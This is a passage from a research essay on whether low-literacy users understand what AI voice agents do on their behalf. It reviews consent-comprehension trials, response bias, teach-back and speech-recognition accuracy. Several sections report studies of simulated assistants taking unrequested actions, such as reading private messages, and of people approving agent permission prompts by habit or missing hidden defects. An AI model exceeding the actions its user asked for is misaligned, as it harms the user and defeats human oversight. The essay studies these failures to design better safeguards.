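The first view depends on callers understanding an explanation when they hear it. Medical researchers have long explained trials aloud to people who cannot read, and a few have measured how much those people understood.

### A randomised trial in the Gambia

In *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia*, Afolabi, McGrath and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 311 adults who were eligible for a real malaria treatment trial to hear it explained in one of two ways. More than three quarters of the adults had no formal education.

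Trained field staff explained the trial face to face to 156 people. The three main Gambian languages have no standard written form, so the staff translated an English information sheet aloud into the listener's language. This took 30 to 35 minutes. The other 155 people watched a video of about 19 minutes on a laptop. Members of the trial team acted out what would happen, while a recorded voice explained the scenes in Mandinka, Fula or Wolof. Animations showed side effects that were hard to act, such as dark urine.

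Everyone then took a 26-question test. *Digitised audio questionnaire for assessment of informed consent comprehension* (Afolabi, Bojang and colleagues, 2014) describes how it was developed. A laptop plays each question in the participant's own language, and the participant answers aloud or points to a symbol such as a star, a fish or a bicycle. Practice questions come first, for people who have never taken a test. One asks what *domoda*, a local soup, is made from (groundnuts). Seventeen questions measure recall by having participants choose from a set of answers. The other nine measure understanding, and participants answer them in their own words.

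Immediately after consenting, participants who watched the video had a median score of 64%, compared with 40% for those who listened to staff. The video group also scored higher at all four follow-up tests over the next 28 days and forgot more slowly. Afolabi and colleagues estimated that a typical viewer would take 67 days to lose half of their first score, compared with 41 days for a typical listener, though both estimates are extrapolated beyond the last test.

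The 40% is worse than it looks, because listeners may have earned points for saying "I don't know". The scoring scheme published with the questionnaire gives one point for that answer on each of the 26 questions, out of a total of 100 points. If the trial used the same scheme, someone who gave that answer to every question would have scored 26. The typical listener scored only 14 points more, after half an hour with a trained native speaker. This is a poor result for the first view, because the staff did roughly what an agent would have to do under that view. The video's 64% is more encouraging, but viewers still missed about a third of the material.

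### Who understood less

Women were less likely than men to score at or above the median (odds ratio 0.29), even after the researchers allowed for other characteristics. Schooling made no significant difference once they had done so. The median scores in each group suggest that the type of explanation affected how far people differed:

| | Watched the video | Listened to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 68% | 45% |
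| Women | 67% | 39% |
| Basse province | 67.5% | 44% |
| Jahaly province | 67% | 33% |

Among those who listened to staff, men scored 6 points higher than women, and people in Basse scored 11 points higher than people in Jahaly. Among those who watched the video, both gaps almost disappeared. One plausible reason is that some staff explained better than others, while everyone who watched the video in the same language heard the same words. A voice agent with fixed wording would be just as consistent.

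Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The medians for men and women in the video group are 68% and 67%, so the group's overall median should lie between them, but it is reported as 64%. According to the text, people with formal schooling scored higher, but in the table they scored lower. These look like reporting errors, and they are much too small to account for the gap between the two explanations.

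The finding about schooling is less reliable because only 70 of the 311 people had any formal education, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. When Afolabi and colleagues tested the questionnaire on 247 participants in two other Gambian trials, scores did differ by education.

### A thumbprint as a promise

Five weeks after joining, 119 of the participants took part in focus groups. They generally agreed that signing or thumbprinting the form committed a person to the study. One said that whoever puts a hand to the paper has "promised to be part of the study". Most of those who had listened to staff thought it morally wrong to leave early, while most of those who had seen the video said they could leave at any time. One person in the video group had expected the doctors to be angry with anyone who left, until the "film" showed otherwise.

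Rekha might likewise hear that she can cancel, remember it correctly and still feel that cancelling would break her word. Besides telling her that she can cancel, an agent could address this feeling, for example by telling her about a woman who cancelled the next day and lost nothing.

In the focus groups, most of the people who had listened to staff could not describe the trial's risks. A man who had watched the video showed his understanding of one risk by comparing the dark urine in its animation to something familiar. He said the medicine could make someone urinate *wonjo*, a dark red hibiscus drink.

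### An idea with no everyday equivalent

The video left some topics unclear. *Multimedia Informed Consent Tool for a Low Literacy African Research Population* (Afolabi, Bojang and colleagues, 2014) describes a pilot in which 42 healthy volunteers watched it and took the same test. They did well on side effects, averaging 4.36 points out of 5. They understood randomisation least, averaging 0.02 points out of 3 when asked to pick how the researchers divided participants into groups. Because "I don't know" earns one point, that average means one volunteer chose "I don't know" and the other 41 chose a wrong answer.

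A warning about headaches is easier to follow than an explanation of randomisation, because most people have had a headache and few have had a doctor choose their treatment by lot. In the main trial's focus groups, most people who had seen the video could describe randomisation, so people without schooling can understand the idea. But by then they had been randomised themselves, whereas the volunteers had only watched the video.

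Paying a shopkeeper is familiar to Rekha, like the headache, but a mandate is closer to randomisation, because few people have given a machine permission that continues after the conversation ends. She is therefore likely to understand "250 rupees to Ramesh" more easily than "I can keep paying him until March". This is another reason to let her approve a few payments herself before asking her for a mandate.

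The volunteers scored higher when they took the test again a week later. The study had no comparison group, and Afolabi and colleagues suggest that the first test may have taught people, since the researchers cleared up confusion along the way. Teach-back also relies on people learning from being questioned and corrected.

The pilot also shows why it helps to prepare an explanation in advance. Before any volunteer saw the video, reviewers noticed that a narrator had said "lower abdominal pain" instead of "abdominal pain", and that the list of side effects left out nausea. The team had to correct each error only once for all future viewers.

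### Three explanations in Uganda

In the hand-gel study in Uganda, Ditai and colleagues compared three ways of giving information to 30 pregnant women. They read the information sheet aloud to 10 women, took 11 through an illustrated flip chart and showed nine a video. The video had few pictures and mostly showed someone reading the sheet like a newsreader. The researchers used one method each week and did not assign women at random.

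On the follow-up test, the average scores were 76.7 for reading aloud, 84.8 for the flip chart and 92.6 for the video. Those averages seem to cover only three of the five questions. Including the other two, which all the women got right, raises the scores to roughly 86, 91 and 96. The differences were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with about ten women in each group.

The women's ratings of their own understanding did differ significantly, and were higher for the flip chart and the video than for reading aloud. Nineteen of the 30 preferred the flip chart, often because the pictures helped them follow. One also liked being able to ask questions during it. Yet only six of the 11 women who had used the flip chart knew whom to notify after giving birth, compared with six of the 10 who had heard the sheet read aloud. People can prefer an explanation and feel they understand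 it better without learning what they need to do.

### Trials among people who can read

Video has helped less among people with more schooling. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, Gouda, Glover and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,535 people considering joining a heart and obesity study in the United States to four groups. All got an 11-page consent text, and three groups also got a video of about 13 minutes, presented by a doctor, a patient or an animation. The researchers then tested those who agreed to join. Of the 884 people in the analysis, 86% got at least five of seven questions right, and none of the videos improved comprehension compared with the text alone.

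*Acceptability and effectiveness of a study information video*, by Mwaturura, Simms and colleagues (2025), reports a similar result from Zimbabwe. The 921 participants were 18 to 24 years old, and about nine in ten had secondary schooling. Some watched a video, while the others received a short information sheet, which the researcher usually read aloud. Both groups averaged 25.4 out of 30 for comprehension. *Short-Form Video Informed Consent Compared With Written Consent* also found similar comprehension with video and text among young people, about 85% of whom reported high health literacy.

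Changing the text can help readers more. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) gave 334 US adults one of three forms about the same stroke-prevention trial:

| Form | Words | Average score | Named the most common risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7,080 | 65.7% | 31.1% |
| Medium, in plain language | 3,941 | 79.3% | 68.2% |
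| Short, in plain language | 1,376 | 69.3% | 57.3% |

The medium form did best, and the short one did not score significantly higher overall than the original. Cutting words therefore helps only up to a point, after which the form starts to lose things people need. But the medium form would take 26 minutes to read aloud at 150 words a minute, and few callers would listen that long, so a voice agent has to choose fewer points and explain each fully. The plainer wording also did not help people with less education more than others, so a developer can't assume that simple sentences alone will close the gap between the two groups.

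Almost everyone in this experiment felt well informed, including 93% of those who read the original form, although fewer than a third of them could name the most common risk. People might have hesitated if they had felt uninformed, but failing to understand doesn't seem to stop them from agreeing. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to consider a children's learning app and tested them on its privacy policy. Among parents who scored below the 80% threshold and were not sent back to the policy, 97.3% still consented.

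### Why video may help some people and not others

The clearest difference between these trials is that the video supplemented a text in the US and replaced a spoken translation of an English document in the Gambia. The US participants had to be able to read the text and could go back to it, while most of the Gambian participants had no text to fall back on. The Gambians also had much more room to improve, whereas most of the Americans passed their test without any video.

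A phone call can carry the recorded words of the Gambian video but not its acted scenes, so for a phone agent it also matters which part of the video produced its effect. The Zimbabwean result suggests that the words matter a good deal. Most people in both groups there listened to wording that the researchers had prepared. Only one group also had pictures, and the two groups scored the same. The smaller gaps in the Gambia between men and women and between provinces also fit this explanation.

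But the Zimbabweans had far more schooling, and most of their questions were yes-or-no, so the test may have missed an advantage from pictures. The *wonjo* comparison and the Ugandan women's comments suggest that pictures do help. Until someone separates the effects of voice and pictures, developers should not expect a voice-only version to produce the full Gambian gain.

Prepared wording can also be hard to follow. The Zimbabwean sheet used *njodzi nekusagadzikana* for "risks and discomfort", which a 24-year-old man called "deep Shona". Another man said the Ndebele text was unlike what people read on WhatsApp. Both had trouble with formal vocabulary in languages they spoke. Rekha could have the same trouble if an agent translated an official English notice into correct but formal Hindi.

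Conversation may improve understanding more than presentation does. An earlier review, cited by Afolabi and colleagues in the pilot paper, found that longer discussion raised comprehension by about half a standard deviation, while multimedia had no clear effect. Gouda and colleagues point to a biobank trial in which adding 13 interactive questions improved understanding. In *Evaluation of two communication tools, slideshow and theater*, Palmeirim, Mohammed and colleagues (2021) found that a spoken information session on Pemba Island in Tanzania worked significantly better than a consent form alone, though gaps remained. A voice agent can stop after each point and ask a question, even over a basic phone that can't show a film.

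### Factory workers in Lahore

In all of these studies, people wrote the explanations. For *(Mis-)Informed Consent*, Pervez, Rahat and colleagues (2026) had AI models write them instead. They recruited 34 workers at a factory in Lahore, Pakistan, all of whom said they had difficulty with text-heavy apps. The ten women had spent an average of two years in school, and the 24 men nearly eight.

The researchers first gave the workers a finance app's privacy policy. Eight could not read it at all, nine recognised only letters, and two could read only small words. Seven read it without understanding it, six understood some of it, and two could explain it. The policy was in English, as most are in Pakistan, so some of the workers who struggled with it can read Urdu.

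Twenty-eight workers did not remember an app asking them for permission. Seven said they had never seen such a request, even after the researchers showed them a printed example. Some may have forgotten, but eight relied on a relative, shopkeeper or other trusted person to install their apps. That person would usually have seen the request instead. One worker said the girl who installed her apps had told her that her data was protected. For these users, even a clear spoken explanation during installation would usually be heard by the person installing the app instead.

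Pervez and colleagues also examined 50 apps, most of them for loans and other financial services, and judged that 40 asked for more access than they needed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised each privacy policy in at most 250 words, covering what the app collected, why, and what could go wrong. The researchers then used an AI prompt to put the summaries into everyday Urdu and a speech program to read them aloud. Two lawyers checked ten summaries and found nothing invented, though two needed small corrections.

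The team added AI-made pictures that were alarming on purpose. For access to location, the picture showed a stranger tracking a home. For the camera, it showed someone recording a family's private moments. The workers rated how they felt about installing a finance app before the explanation, after the Urdu audio, and again after the audio with pictures:

| | Before | After the audio | After the audio and pictures |
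|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 88% confident, 21% distrustful | 86% cautious, 7% confident, 7% neutral | 94% cautious, 6% neutral |
| Women | 73% confident, 17% neutral | 42% cautious, 45% neutral, 13% confident | 92% cautious, 5% confident |

Most of the workers evidently moved from confident to cautious, but the percentages can't all be right. The men's first ratings add up to 109%. There were ten women, so the women's percentages should all be multiples of ten, but none is. The paper also gives two breakdowns of schooling, one with 12 workers who had nine or more years and another with two.

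Even if the percentages were correct, greater caution would not show greater understanding. A worker might call herself cautious because she had learned that the app could read her contacts and use them to shame her if she missed a payment, or only because she had noticed that the voice and picture were meant to frighten her. The researchers didn't test what anyone had learned from the audio, and they had no comparison group that heard a different message.

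Including a trustworthy app would have helped to distinguish understanding from fear. Someone who understands the explanations should become wary of the predatory lender but stay willing to use the honest bank, while someone who is merely frightened will avoid both. Fear may be enough to protect people from loan apps that blackmail borrowers, because refusing is usually the safe choice. But if Rekha refuses her maternity benefit, she loses money she is entitled to. Pervez and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures could put people off legitimate financial services, and that they did not test the pictures' psychological effects separately.

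### An experiment with agents

No study described here has randomised people with low literacy to different spoken explanations from an agent that acts for them. Maurya's phone survey in India came closest to the right setting, but it was not randomised and did not test understanding. A better experiment would assign each caller at random to one of four explanations of the same payment and the same enrolment, in the same voice:

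- the text of the permission screen, read aloud
- the same facts in everyday words, which local speakers have checked
- the everyday version with a short story about someone like the caller
- the everyday version with teach-back after each point.

Comparing the first two would show how much the wording matters. Comparing the second with the third would show whether a story can produce some of the effect of the acted scenes, and comparing the second with the fourth would show what conversation adds.

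The test should then measure what callers can do. The wrong-amount test suggested earlier for warm and flat voices would work here, with a small sum in a practice account. The researchers would ask each caller to cancel a mandate the next day. They would also offer her a real benefit and a disguised insurance policy. They would count wrong refusals as well as wrong acceptances, because an explanation that frightened callers into refusing everything would otherwise score well. Repeating the tasks after a month would show what callers can still do.

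The Gambian team calculated that it needed 137 people per group to detect a 20-point difference, so a study with four groups would need about 550 people, plus somewhat more to allow for dropouts and multiple comparisons. If callers who only heard the permission screen caught nearly as many errors as the other groups, the first view would be right about explanation. If only the callers who answered questions did well, agents should check understanding before serious actions. If many callers in every group approved the wrong amount, better explanations would not be enough, and users would need a witness or a strict limit.

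## What a "yes" or a correct answer shows

An agent can't observe what Rekha has understood, only her replies, such as a yes, a quiz answer or a sentence in her own words. She could give any of these without having followed the explanation, and how often that happens depends partly on how the agent asks.

### Three measures in Tanzania

MacQueen and colleagues compared three ways of checking understanding in their mock HIV-prevention trial. They recruited 80 women who had never taken part in clinical research, at places such as bars, guest houses and food stalls in the Mwanza region. A research assistant read each woman the long consent form aloud in Kiswahili. Half the women, chosen at random, then took a true/false quiz, and the other half answered open questions on the same 39 points. Afterwards, every woman rated how easy each point was to understand.

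| Average out of 39 | True/false group | Open-question group |
|---|---|---|
| Points right on the test | 32.4 | 23.8 |
| Points the women rated as easy | 34.4 | 33.4 |

The two groups felt about equally well informed, but measured understanding was 83% on the quiz and 61% on the open questions. Each woman took only one of the tests, so the results don't show how the same woman would have scored on both. But because the women were randomly assigned, the two groups had probably understood about the same amount.

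Guessing could explain most of the gap. A woman who knew 26 of the 39 points, close to the open-question average, and tossed a coin for the rest would score about 32 on the quiz. Some women might also have answered "true" whenever they were unsure. Because 27 of the 39 statements were true, answering "true" to all of them would have scored 69%. The quiz group scored higher on every topic except voluntariness, the only topic where most of the statements were false. That fits a tendency to agree, but it rests on three statements.

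The open questions probably missed some of what the women knew. The women had to mention eight points about benefits in response to one question and a few follow-up prompts, and on average they mentioned fewer than half. MacQueen and colleagues add that cultural or gender norms may have made some women reluctant to say much. Scores on the open questions ranged from 3 to 38, so an agent that turned away low scorers might reject women who had understood but said little.

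The self-ratings are the least useful measure because the researchers read out a correct statement of each point before asking how easy it was to understand. A woman could truthfully call the statement easy even if she had missed that point the first time. Asking "Do you understand?" has the same weakness.

Only three of the 80 women could not read a simple sentence, so the comparison is better evidence about the questions than about people like Rekha.

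### Feeling informed

*Understanding Informed Consent* (Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues, 2026) reports an online test of 275 Romanian adults. They read about a minor diagnostic procedure, answered eight multiple-choice questions and rated their own understanding. They averaged 6.81 out of 8 on the questions and 4.22 out of 5 on the self-rating.

Many individuals misjudged themselves, even though those averages look consistent. The correlation between confidence and score was 0.35, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the most confident people always scored highest. Confidence therefore gave some indication of the score, but an agent that relied on it would often be wrong. Self-reported familiarity with medical terms had no significant relationship with the score. About 71% of participants had a university degree, and all participants answered in writing.

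People who supervise agents make similar mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents on programming tasks. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Hearing the correct details read back could reassure Rekha in the same way, even when the agent has opened the wrong form.

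### Facts and inferences

Someone can also remember the facts but fail to apply them to herself. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* (Chan, Silberman and colleagues, 2025) studied 99 caregivers and 76 young patients at a children's hospital in Toronto. The researchers explained a real registry for children with one type of arthritis, either on video or in writing, then asked 12 true/false questions. Eleven were about facts in the explanation. The twelfth asked whether the participant was eligible to join, which required comparing the registry's rules with their own situation.

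About 90% of the factual answers were right, but only about 35% of people got the eligibility question right. The format made no difference. Guessing at random would have given 50%, so something must have pushed people towards the wrong answer. Most participants were ineligible, and they may have assumed that a hospital would not explain a registry to people who couldn't join it. Chan and colleagues suggest that inference is harder than recall, or that neither format explained eligibility clearly. With only one such question, the study can't separate these explanations.

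The same thing could happen with Rekha's enrolment. Suppose the benefit goes only to women who register at a clinic before their sixth month. She might repeat that rule correctly without realising she has never registered. An agent could ask, "Have you done everything you need to do to get the money, or is something left?" If she answers that nothing is left, the agent has found a mistake it would have missed by asking only about the rule.

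### Why people agree

People may agree out of deference to someone of higher status, or out of politeness, since people helping a researcher often want the work to succeed. In the best-known measurement of these effects on people trying out new technology, *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) interviewed 450 men in Bangalore. Some were auto rickshaw drivers and others were students at an elite science institute.

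In the first experiment, an interviewer played the same 21-second music clip on two identical phones. She told each man that one phone used her new video player, then asked which clip looked better or whether they looked the same. Of the 200 men, 103 preferred her clip, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference, so her clip was 2.5 times as popular as an identical one. When a foreign interviewer spoke to the drivers through a translator, 35 chose her clip and seven chose the other, raising the ratio to five.

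In the second experiment, the researchers made one clip visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. They tested drivers in three groups of 50:

| What the drivers heard | Preferred the worse clip | Preferred the better clip | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing linking the interviewer to either clip | 8% | 76% | 16% |
| The worse clip was the local interviewer's | 36% | 58% | 6% |
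| The worse clip was the foreign interviewer's | 54% | 38% | 8% |

The students were less easily swayed, but 10 of 50 chose the foreign interviewer's worse clip, compared with 1 of 50 when she claimed neither.

Chance could explain the difference between 54% and 38% among the drivers with the foreign interviewer, but the rise from 8% to 54% is much too large for that. The foreign interviewer always had a translator with the drivers, so the experiment can't show whether her status or the extra person mattered more. All the participants were men and both interviewers were women.

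Many of the men also gave detailed reasons for their choice. One student praised the frame rate of one clip, though the two clips were identical. Dell and colleagues concluded that people seemed to believe what they said. If so, asking Rekha whether she is sure won't help much, and even when asked an open question, she can sincerely explain something false. The agent has to compare her answer with a known fact.

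There seems to be no direct replication. Dell worked on a follow-up, *You Can Always Do Better!* (Vashistha, Okeke and colleagues, 2018), which examined how social proof (the apparent opinions of other people) affects the same bias.

A third reason for agreeing is fear of losing a service. One correct answer in the Tanzanian quiz was that refusing the trial would not affect a woman's health care. MacQueen and colleagues note that people in poorer countries often do badly on such questions, and that this may reflect experience more than misunderstanding, because rights that exist on paper can be hard to use. Rekha may hear that she can refuse and still suspect that the office staff will hold it against her.

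It's unclear how far these effects occur when a machine asks the questions. Chang and Krosnick (2010) randomly assigned people to answer survey questions either on a computer or by speaking to an interviewer over an intercom. People who used the computer gave fewer careless answers and fewer answers that merely sounded good. With a voice agent, there is no person to please, but the agent talks like one, and a caller may treat it as an official. The test proposed earlier, with a warm voice and a flat one, would help here.

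In the meantime, a developer can borrow remedies from field research. The World Bank's research blog recommends separating a survey from the programme it evaluates, and measuring what people do instead of what they say. The benefit office could therefore ask the questions itself, in a recorded voice, so that Rekha doesn't have to correct the agent directly. The agent can also avoid suggesting an answer. If it asks "How much should Ramesh get?" instead of "I've put 250, is that right?", Rekha has to supply the amount herself and can't simply agree.

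### Approving by habit

People who can read an agent's outputs also approve requests too readily, often because they see so many. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an earlier published figure of 93%. But when the agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time.

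Most prompts concern routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore reports a test with 1,053 paid testers in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which gives it a reason to stress how badly people do.

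Programmers' accounts suggest a milder version of the same problem. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48% said they read permission requests carefully and 21% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. But many were more careful when an action seemed risky, with 77% saying they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain wider access.

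*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 US adults from outside the software industry, who are closer to ordinary customers. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action took about eight seconds on each and approved 40% of the unrequested ones.

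They did approve some actions more often than others. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 11 let it buy a $25 lounge pass. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since people can welcome help they didn't request. It is harder to explain why 12 of the 34 let the assistant read private messages it didn't need for the task.

Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about acts they hadn't requested, they approved 67% of them. This group saw only the acts that needed their approval under their own rules, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 40%. It is still a warning for the fourth view. If a payment above Rekha's limit only triggers another question, the limit protects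 her only as well as her answer does. People in every group reported feeling in control.

Supervision can work when something visibly goes wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of websites designed to manipulate their users, people often stopped an agent when it did something they didn't expect. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising the agent. But they also focused on the path the agent chose and noticed less of the rest of the page. Rekha can't see the page, so she would notice an unexpected step only if the agent told her.

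### Guessing and always saying yes

Suppose the agent reads Rekha five true/false statements about the enrolment and requires at least four correct answers. If she guessed each answer by tossing a coin, there would be 32 equally likely sets of answers. One set has all five right and five sets have exactly four right, so she would pass six times in 32, or 19% of the time. If the agent let her try again with new statements, her chance of passing at least once would rise to 34%.

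Always saying yes can work even better. If four of the five statements are true, a caller who agrees with everything passes every time, whether or not she listened. Changing the questions affects these two callers differently:

| Check | Random guesser passes | Caller who agrees with everything passes |
|---|---|---|
| Five statements, four of them true, four right to pass | 19% | Always |
| Five statements, three of them true, four right to pass | 19% | Never |
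| Five statements, three of them true, all five right to pass | 3% | Never |
| Five choices between two outcomes, four right to pass | 19% | "Yes" is not an answer |
| Five choices among three outcomes, four right to pass | 5% | "Yes" is not an answer |

Reversed items, meaning false statements that the caller has to reject, guard against callers saying yes out of habit but not against guessing. If the pass mark is too low, a caller can also pass despite accepting a false statement. With three true statements and two false ones, a caller who rejects one false statement and agrees with everything else still gets four out of five right. This is another reason to require a correct answer on every essential point.

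False statements in a spoken quiz should be short and positive, such as "The clinic will keep a bed for you." The Tanzanian quiz included the statement that taking part "does not include bringing bottles of pills" to every visit. The right answer was "false", so listeners had to reject a negative, and some probably answered wrongly because the grammar confused them. The agent should correct a false statement as soon as the user answers, or she may remember it as something the agent told her.

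Asking her to choose between two concrete outcomes avoids the negative, and she can't answer by just agreeing. The agent can ask, "Will this form get you a bed at the clinic, or money from the benefit office?" Both answers must sound plausible, and the agent should vary their order in case she tends to repeat the last thing she heard. A third option makes a lucky guess less likely but gives her more to keep in mind.

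Open questions are the hardest to answer by guessing, though they depend on fair marking and on Rekha's willingness to talk. For her enrolment, the agent could combine the methods by asking her to choose between the bed and the money, and then asking two open questions: what the office will learn about her, and what she still has to do herself. A coin toss would help her only with the first question, and she would have to get all three right. The agent would explain again after any mistake.

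### What trials of teach-back have found

Teach-back relies on open questions and adds a new explanation after each mistake, so it should both reveal misunderstanding and reduce it. The trials mostly tested whether it reduces it. Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants, six of them from the United States. They rated how certain the evidence was for each outcome:

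| Outcome | Trials | Result | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the right dose of medicine | 2 | Fewer errors in both | Moderate |
| Knowledge of the medicine or a safe dose | 3 | Better on some questions | Low |
| Asthma control | 1 | Better after three months | Low |
| Blood sugar in diabetes | 1 | Better than routine teaching, not clearly better than multimedia | Low |
| Diabetes self-care | 1 | Better than routine teaching, not clearly better than multimedia | Very low |
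| Use of asthma care | 2 | Mixed | Very low |
| Care of children's teeth | 2 | No consistent benefit | Very low |
| Caregivers' confidence in their abilities | 1 | Better than routine teaching | Very low |

The dosing results are the most relevant to an agent because researchers observed what parents did. In a 2008 trial by Yin and colleagues, 5.4% of parents whose instruction included teach-back made a large error with a daily medicine, compared with 47.8% of the others. Carroll and colleagues found errors at home in 30.4% of families with the programme and 54.2% of those without it.

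Carroll and colleagues also asked what parents knew. Nearly 79% of those in the programme could name at least two side effects, compared with 19% of the others. But the groups did not differ significantly in knowing what the medicine was for or how often to give it, so parents in the programme dosed better without doing significantly better on every question.

The trials were not strong. Şenol and colleagues assessed 14 results from the nine trials for risk of bias. They rated five as high risk and had some concerns about the other nine results. In a trial about safe doses of painkillers, 71% of the teach-back group named a safe dose, compared with 45% of the others, but the researchers reached only 35 of the 66 people assigned to teach-back.

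Most of the programmes also combined teach-back with plain language, pictures, demonstrations or a marked syringe, any of which might have caused the improvement. A trial by Chen and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of teach-back by adding it to a visual guide to how much toothpaste a child needs. Teach-back made no significant difference among the 85 caregivers. The trial was small and the task was easy to show in a picture, so teach-back may still help with tasks that are harder to draw.

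The evidence from adults is similarly mixed. Şenol and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of trials in which confidence and some health behaviours improved, but the effect on knowledge varied. The review *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* found the most consistent gains in self-care, such as managing symptoms after leaving hospital. Several of the studies it covered did not assign patients at random.

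This evidence gives a developer a reasonable case for using teach-back to explain the enrolment, but a weaker one for using it to decide who may enrol. These trials did not test whether people who passed later made better decisions than people who failed.

### Whether a check predicts what people do

The studies that compare scores with decisions find little connection between them. In Romania, people who said they would sign the form scored about the same as people who would not. In Tanzania, 73 of the 80 women were willing to join the imaginary trial, and the seven who refused had scores from 22 to 39. This doesn't show that the tests were useless, because a sensible person could accept or refuse either offer, so nobody can tell which decisions were mistakes.

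A better study would use acts that the participants clearly did not want. Yan's experiment is a starting point, because people stated their preferences for some of the acts before the simulated day began. Among those who decided on every act, the assistant's final actions matched these earlier preferences about 75% of the time. In the practice-account experiment suggested earlier, researchers could also ask callers for their instructions first, then have the agent propose some acts that break them.

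Before the agent proposed anything, each caller would take one randomly chosen check: a plain yes, a true/false quiz, a set of concrete choices or teach-back. The study would also have to keep callers who failed, so that the researchers could see what they did. Over the following week, the agent would propose acts the caller had said she did not want, such as starting a monthly payment. The researchers would count how often she refused, corrected or cancelled these acts, and how often she stopped acts she did want.

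If 60% of callers who passed a check stopped the unwanted acts, compared with 40% of those who failed, the researchers would need roughly 100 callers in each group to detect the difference reliably. They would also compare overall results across the four checks, because teach-back might help everyone without separating callers who understood from those who did not. In that case, the agent should use teach-back to explain, but should not refuse to act when someone fails it. If callers who passed approved the wrong payments as often as those who failed, a correct answer would give the agent no better reason to proceed than a plain yes.

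## How accurately speech systems carry names, numbers and answers

Every spoken safeguard depends on the agent and the caller hearing each other correctly. The closest evidence of whether they do comes from FormBharo (Hindi for "fill the form"), the maternal-health phone agent that Dalmia and colleagues built. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that runs health programmes by mobile phone, is piloting it with Hindi-speaking mothers in rural Maharashtra.

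### How FormBharo fills in a form

The agent asks one question at a time and handles each answer in five steps:

1. A speech recogniser turns the answer into text once the caller has been silent for about 0.6 seconds.
2. A language model picks out the values the form needs, such as "3" from "my pregnancy is three months along". It also writes a short acknowledgement, such as "theek hai" (all right), which the caller hears while the rest of the system works.
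3. Ordinary program code checks the values. A phone number must have ten digits, for example, and a child's date of birth must be in the past.
4. The same code picks the next question, or repeats the last one if the answer failed its check. It asks for the month of pregnancy only if the caller has said she is pregnant.
5. A second language model words the question, and a synthetic voice speaks it slightly more slowly than normal.

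The code repairs some of the language model's mistakes. One model failed 4% of the extraction tests on clean transcripts because it returned numbers in the wrong format, but the code converted them and every field ended up right. But the code can reject only impossible answers, so if Rekha says she is five months pregnant and the recogniser writes "three", the form accepts it.

After several failed attempts to get a caller's name, clinic or ID digits, the agent leaves that field blank and moves on. If it can't get her district or month of pregnancy, it ends the call. A caller could therefore miss out on enrolment at the second question because the system fails to recognise her accent.

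### Clean transcripts and real speech

Dalmia and colleagues tested the agent on five invented callers. They followed each caller down every path through the form, which gave 240 calls. Five Hindi-speaking women recorded the answers in four ways, making 960 simulated calls: in good conditions, with background chatter, at a different distance from the microphone, and unusually fast or slowly. The team drew 3,760 single-turn tests from these calls, half on picking out the values and half on wording the next question or ending the call. They also ran whole calls and measured the share of fields that were right at the end.

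The best language models made almost no mistakes when they received a perfect transcript. GPT-5.5 picked out the right values in 99.8% of the tests, and two of Google's Gemini models got every field right. With transcripts of real speech, the typical model did noticeably worse:

| Recogniser | Median share of fields right | Median fall from perfect transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2 | 91.8% | 7.4 points |
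| Saaras v3 | 90.7% | 7.7 points |
| Nova-3 | 85.5% | 13.6 points |

Dalmia and colleagues chose the Scribe v2 recogniser with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a combination that got 92.5% of fields right. Gemini Pro reached 93.5% but was too slow, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 93.0% but cost more than twice as much. None of the 11 language models did better than 93.5%, although most were nearly perfect on clean text, so a better recogniser would probably help more than a newer language model.

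Word error rate, the usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy, would have been a poor guide to choosing one. It is the number of wrong, missing or extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The five recognisers in the study had word error rates of 83% to 101%, because the measure also counts spelling differences that don't change the meaning. When a language model discounted those differences, the rates fell to between 5.5% and 12.7%. Nova-3 had the lowest word error rate before this adjustment but produced the most wrong fields of the three recognisers in the table.

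The 92.5% could be too low for real calls, because the researchers deliberately chose names and districts that are hard to transcribe and replayed fixed recordings, so a caller could not repeat an answer that had failed a check. It could also be too high, because the answers were scripted and well formed, whereas real callers hesitate, correct themselves and give partial answers. The speakers were five women aged 18 to 35 from two states, and each call had only one kind of disturbance. The tests covered only Hindi and did not measure whether listeners could understand the synthetic voice.

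### From one field to a whole form

A pregnant caller answers eight of FormBharo's questions if she uses one phone number for everything. If each answer has a 92.5% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all eight are right is about 54% (0.925⁸), so nearly half of these forms would contain a mistake.

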